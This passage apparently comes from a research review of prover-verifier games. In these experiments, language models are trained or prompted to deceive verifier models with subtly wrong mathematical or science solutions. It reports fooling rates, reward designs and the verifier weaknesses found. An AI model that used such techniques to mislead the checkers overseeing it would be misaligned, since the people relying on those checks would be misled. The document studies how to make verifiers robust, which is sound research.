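To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers solely to deceive them, using three different rewards. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier pretrained with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier pretrained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. These results measure how much training an attack takes, not what share of errors the verifier detects. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and know of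 no simple way to test a verifier against every deceptive prover in the family.

With one version of the reward, later verifiers did not consistently become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and deceptive solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the reasoning and learned little about errors.

The training also left the helpful prover with an accuracy of about 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. In its deceptive role, the translator receives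 the correct answer and has to argue for a different one, so it doesn't need to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

On school problems, the combined system got 56.9% of answers right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%). A prover trained with the ordinary game got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of the difference. The deceptive translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. But there were only two rounds, and an error again meant a wrong final answer.

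### A prover that starts from five error types

In other experiments, the prover alters one step of a correct solution. The prover in *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from preset error types. Both the prover and the verifier began as copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers prepared the prover using pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K. GPT-4 explained how to turn each correct step into the incorrect one, first choosing one of five predefined error types. The prover learned to imitate these explanations, so during the game it still picks a type before writing the faulty step. Further training can make errors of those types harder to spot, but it does little to push the prover toward new types.

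In the correctness test, another model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none of those from the altered step do.

This strict rule excludes many genuine errors. An altered step does not qualify if the model notices the mistake and recovers even once, or if the step is circular but leads to the right answer. The test could also label a true statement as wrong because it misleads every later attempt.

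Two rounds of training against an adaptive prover raised the verifier's average accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, which contains natural errors. The verifier had trained on short solutions, whereas DeltaBench contains long ones by reasoning models. Its average accuracy on DeltaBench rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because it accepted more of the correct steps (68.2%, up from 45.9%). It caught fewer of the wrong steps (52.8%, down from 64.0%).

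Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining was also difficult. After the first round, the deceptive prover fooled the improved verifier with only 13.2% of its faulty steps. When Chen and colleagues trained the verifier on that contest, its accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, possibly because of overfitting. They got better results by using the original verifier in the second-round contest, where the same prover fooled it 32.5% of the time. The final verifier therefore learned from errors aimed at the original verifier rather than the improved one.

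### Adversarially trained process reward models

In Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, the prover has no list of types to choose from. It receives a correct step from a solution in the MATH dataset and rewrites it, and a PRM accepts or rejects the result. Both are Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The rewards depend on whether the rewritten step is really wrong and on what the PRM decides:

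| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Prover's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Reject | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accept | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Reject | −1 | −1 |

The prover therefore loses more by failing to introduce an error than by getting caught. Suppose a fraction w of its rewritten steps are wrong and the PRM accepts a fraction p of those. The prover's average reward is

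wp − (1 − w).

A prover can earn more reward from crude errors that it makes reliably than from subtle ones that are more likely to fool the PRM. In an invented example, 98% of its attempts at crude errors are actually wrong and 10% of the wrong ones pass, so it earns an average of 0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.078 per step. Only 70% of its attempts at subtler errors are wrong, so it averages 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.02 per step even though 40% of the wrong ones pass.

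Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither model can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They do not claim that their training finds one. At an equilibrium, the PRM might still miss errors, because equilibrium requires only that the PRM cannot do better against this particular prover.

Ordinary software performs the correctness test by comparing the rewritten step with the original. It first discards rewrites that differ too much from the original. For example, the new step must be between half and twice as long, and its edit distance from the original must be no more than 35%. The software then checks whether the two steps are mathematically equivalent and looks for problems such as illegal operations, unmet theorem conditions and inconsistent units.

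These rules limit what the prover can learn. It can't earn a reward for pursuing the wrong strategy over many steps, because it alters only one step and has to stay close to the original. Several of the software's checks are also effectively error types, so the prover's rewards depend partly on a list of errors, even though it never sees one.

One published example shows how the prover's errors changed during training. In the problem, a die has faces numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double; if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll.

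Early in training, the prover counted three odd faces instead of two. Later it misread the rule and doubled every number after an odd roll. Later still, it correctly worked out that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then averaged them equally to get 1/4. Since an even first roll is twice as likely, the answer should be (1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

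The last error is much harder to notice than the first, but all three are familiar types. Kong and colleagues would probably call them a computational error, a problem misinterpretation and a mathematical fact error. This is only one example, and it is odd because the two later steps look too different from the printed original to pass the 35% rule. The prover may have been altering a different step.

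### Better solvers, but which errors?

Juneja and colleagues tested their method by having the trained PRM guide four solvers as they wrote solutions, with up to five attempts at each step. They report that the solvers were more accurate than with ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on automatically generated data that does not adapt to the verifier. The average gain was 3.4 percentage points over five sets of problems, and the gain was 5.3 points on JEEBench, whose problems come from a different source than the training data.

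The gains appear smaller in their published scores. The unweighted average gain over the four solvers is about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. On MATH500, which comes from the same source as the training problems, the adversarially trained PRM was level with ReST-MCTS for one solver and slightly behind for the other three.

These gains are in the solvers' accuracy and don't show that the PRM detects new types of error. It could have helped by catching more errors of familiar types or by rejecting fewer correct steps. Juneja and colleagues also report that the PRM agreed with human labels on part of PRM800K better than the other methods did, but those labels don't record the type of error.

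Some evidence suggests that the PRM remained useful when a prover trained on its scores. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 80.0% for a version rewarded only for correct final answers. By contrast, Tiwari and colleagues reported in March 2026 that high verifier scores diverged from correctness under optimisation.

In one example, the adversarially trained PRM rejected a step that ReST-MCTS accepted. The problem was to evaluate (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1, and the solver got 5 by cancelling x − 1, which is zero there. This error is much like the one in the division proof. Juneja and colleagues describe 5 as the correct answer, but strictly speaking the expression is undefined at x = 1, and 5 is only its limit.

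The new PRM repeatedly missed theorems used without their conditions. One solver wanted to show that, if a, b and c are positive and add up to 3, then

a/(1 + a²) + b/(1 + b²) + c/(1 + c²) ≤ 3/2.

The proof used Jensen's inequality, which here requires the graph of x/(1 + x²) to curve downwards over the whole range of possible values. It does so only up to √3 (about 1.73), while a could be almost 3. The claim is still true, because x/(1 + x²) is never more than 1/2. A test that checked only the conclusion would therefore have counted this invalid proof as correct.

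The other published example concerns an infinite series. The solver applied a test for series whose terms alternate between positive and negative, but in this series the sign changes only after longer and longer runs of terms. The series diverges, because each run of same-sign terms adds up to about 2 in absolute value, so the running total keeps rising and falling by about that amount. Juneja and colleagues comment, incorrectly, that it converges conditionally. Evidently, even people writing about this type of error can find it hard to label correctly.

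Juneja and colleagues suggest that their prover had difficulty producing errors of this type, perhaps because it was too small. Consistent with this, they found that enlarging the prover improved the solvers' results more than enlarging the PRM did. The correctness test may also have contributed. It is supposed to check theorem conditions, but that can require a separate proof. If the software doesn't flag a misapplied theorem as an error, the prover gets a penalty for writing one and learns to avoid it.

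### Provers told to defend a wrong answer

A tester can also ask a capable model to deceive a verifier, without training either. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tried this on the 198 difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the correct answer but had to defend a wrong one. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could question the prover for up to 12 rounds and was not told about the deception.

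When the prompt simply instructed the prover to argue for a plausible wrong answer, the verifier accepted 12 of 198 answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when the prompt also included some information about the verifier and encouraged a more strategic defence. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307).

Zhang and colleagues warn that the two rates cover only these two strategies, not every adaptive prover. The p-value they report fits only if the prover fooled the verifier on 9 questions under the first prompt alone, 15 under the second alone and 3 under both, so at least one prompt succeeded on 27 questions, or 13.6%. A prover that could pick the better prompt for each question would have come closer to the worst case than either prompt did. Some of the variation may be luck, though, because each prompt was run only once per question.

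The verifier accepted a larger share of the prover's wrong answers when they were honest mistakes than when they were deliberate deceptions. When the prover tried to answer the questions honestly, its first answer was wrong 47 times, and the verifier accepted 7 of those answers unchanged (14.9%). The numbers are small, and the honest mistakes presumably came on harder questions, which may also have been harder for the verifier. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, the verifier accepted 32.1% of the prover's wrong answers but only 25.0% of its right ones. A test with deceptive provers can therefore underestimate the risk from honest ones, just as a test with planted errors can overstate how well a verifier handles natural errors.

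Zhang and colleagues also describe checks that limit any prover's chance of getting a false claim accepted. In one example, a prover claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a complete list of 100 requirements for the schedule. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one of them, so a requirement chosen at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing it. If the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time, a faulty schedule passes any one check with probability at most 0.991. The organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of wrongly accepting the schedule below 5%, since 0.991³³² is just under 0.05.

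This bound holds however capable the prover is, because it comes from the complete list of requirements and the random choice, not from testing attacks. The GPQA verifier had no such list and selected what to question on its own.

### What the prover can find

The next table compares the five experiments.

| Experiment | What the prover writes | When its work counts as wrong | Error types supplied |
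|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | A whole solution | The final answer is wrong | None |
| Kim and Lee | A rewritten solution | The final answer is wrong | None |
| Chen and colleagues | One altered step | Another model usually succeeds from the original step and never from the altered one | Five, given to the prover |
| Juneja and colleagues | One altered step | Software compares it with the original step and runs further checks | None for the prover, several within the software |
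| Zhang and colleagues | A defence of a chosen answer | The answer is wrong | None |

The main advantage of an adaptive prover is that it can test for weaknesses nobody has described. For example, it could discover by trial and error that a verifier tends to accept arguments that combine two harmless-looking steps in an unusual way. Training also concentrates on errors the current verifier misses, whereas a fixed set of planted errors may become too easy to catch.

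But training can reinforce a kind of error only after the prover has made it and been rewarded. If the prover has a one-in-a-million chance of making that error in each attempt, it has only about a 10% chance of making it even once in 100,000 attempts. A stronger prover, or one trained on different problems, might make the same error regularly. A verifier that catches one deceptive prover's errors could therefore still be vulnerable to another's.

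In the experiments on school problems, the correctness test also limits which errors the deceptive prover produces. A circular argument for the right answer passes the test, so the prover has no incentive to write one. The verifier's training labels come from the same test, so if such an argument appears in the training data, the verifier learns to accept it, which is worse than having no such example.

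This problem is more serious for proofs, which have no separate final answer to compare. Altering a reference proof works only where a correct proof already exists. Expert graders could replace the automatic test, but training may require thousands of verdicts.

Researchers could test whether adaptive provers make errors that the usual lists don't cover by having people sort the deceptive solutions that fooled the verifier in each round into the categories of an existing list, plus "none of these". If more solutions fell under "none of these" as the rounds went on, the prover would be moving beyond the list. The main results of the four training experiments include no such count, and the few errors they describe in detail fit types that were already known.
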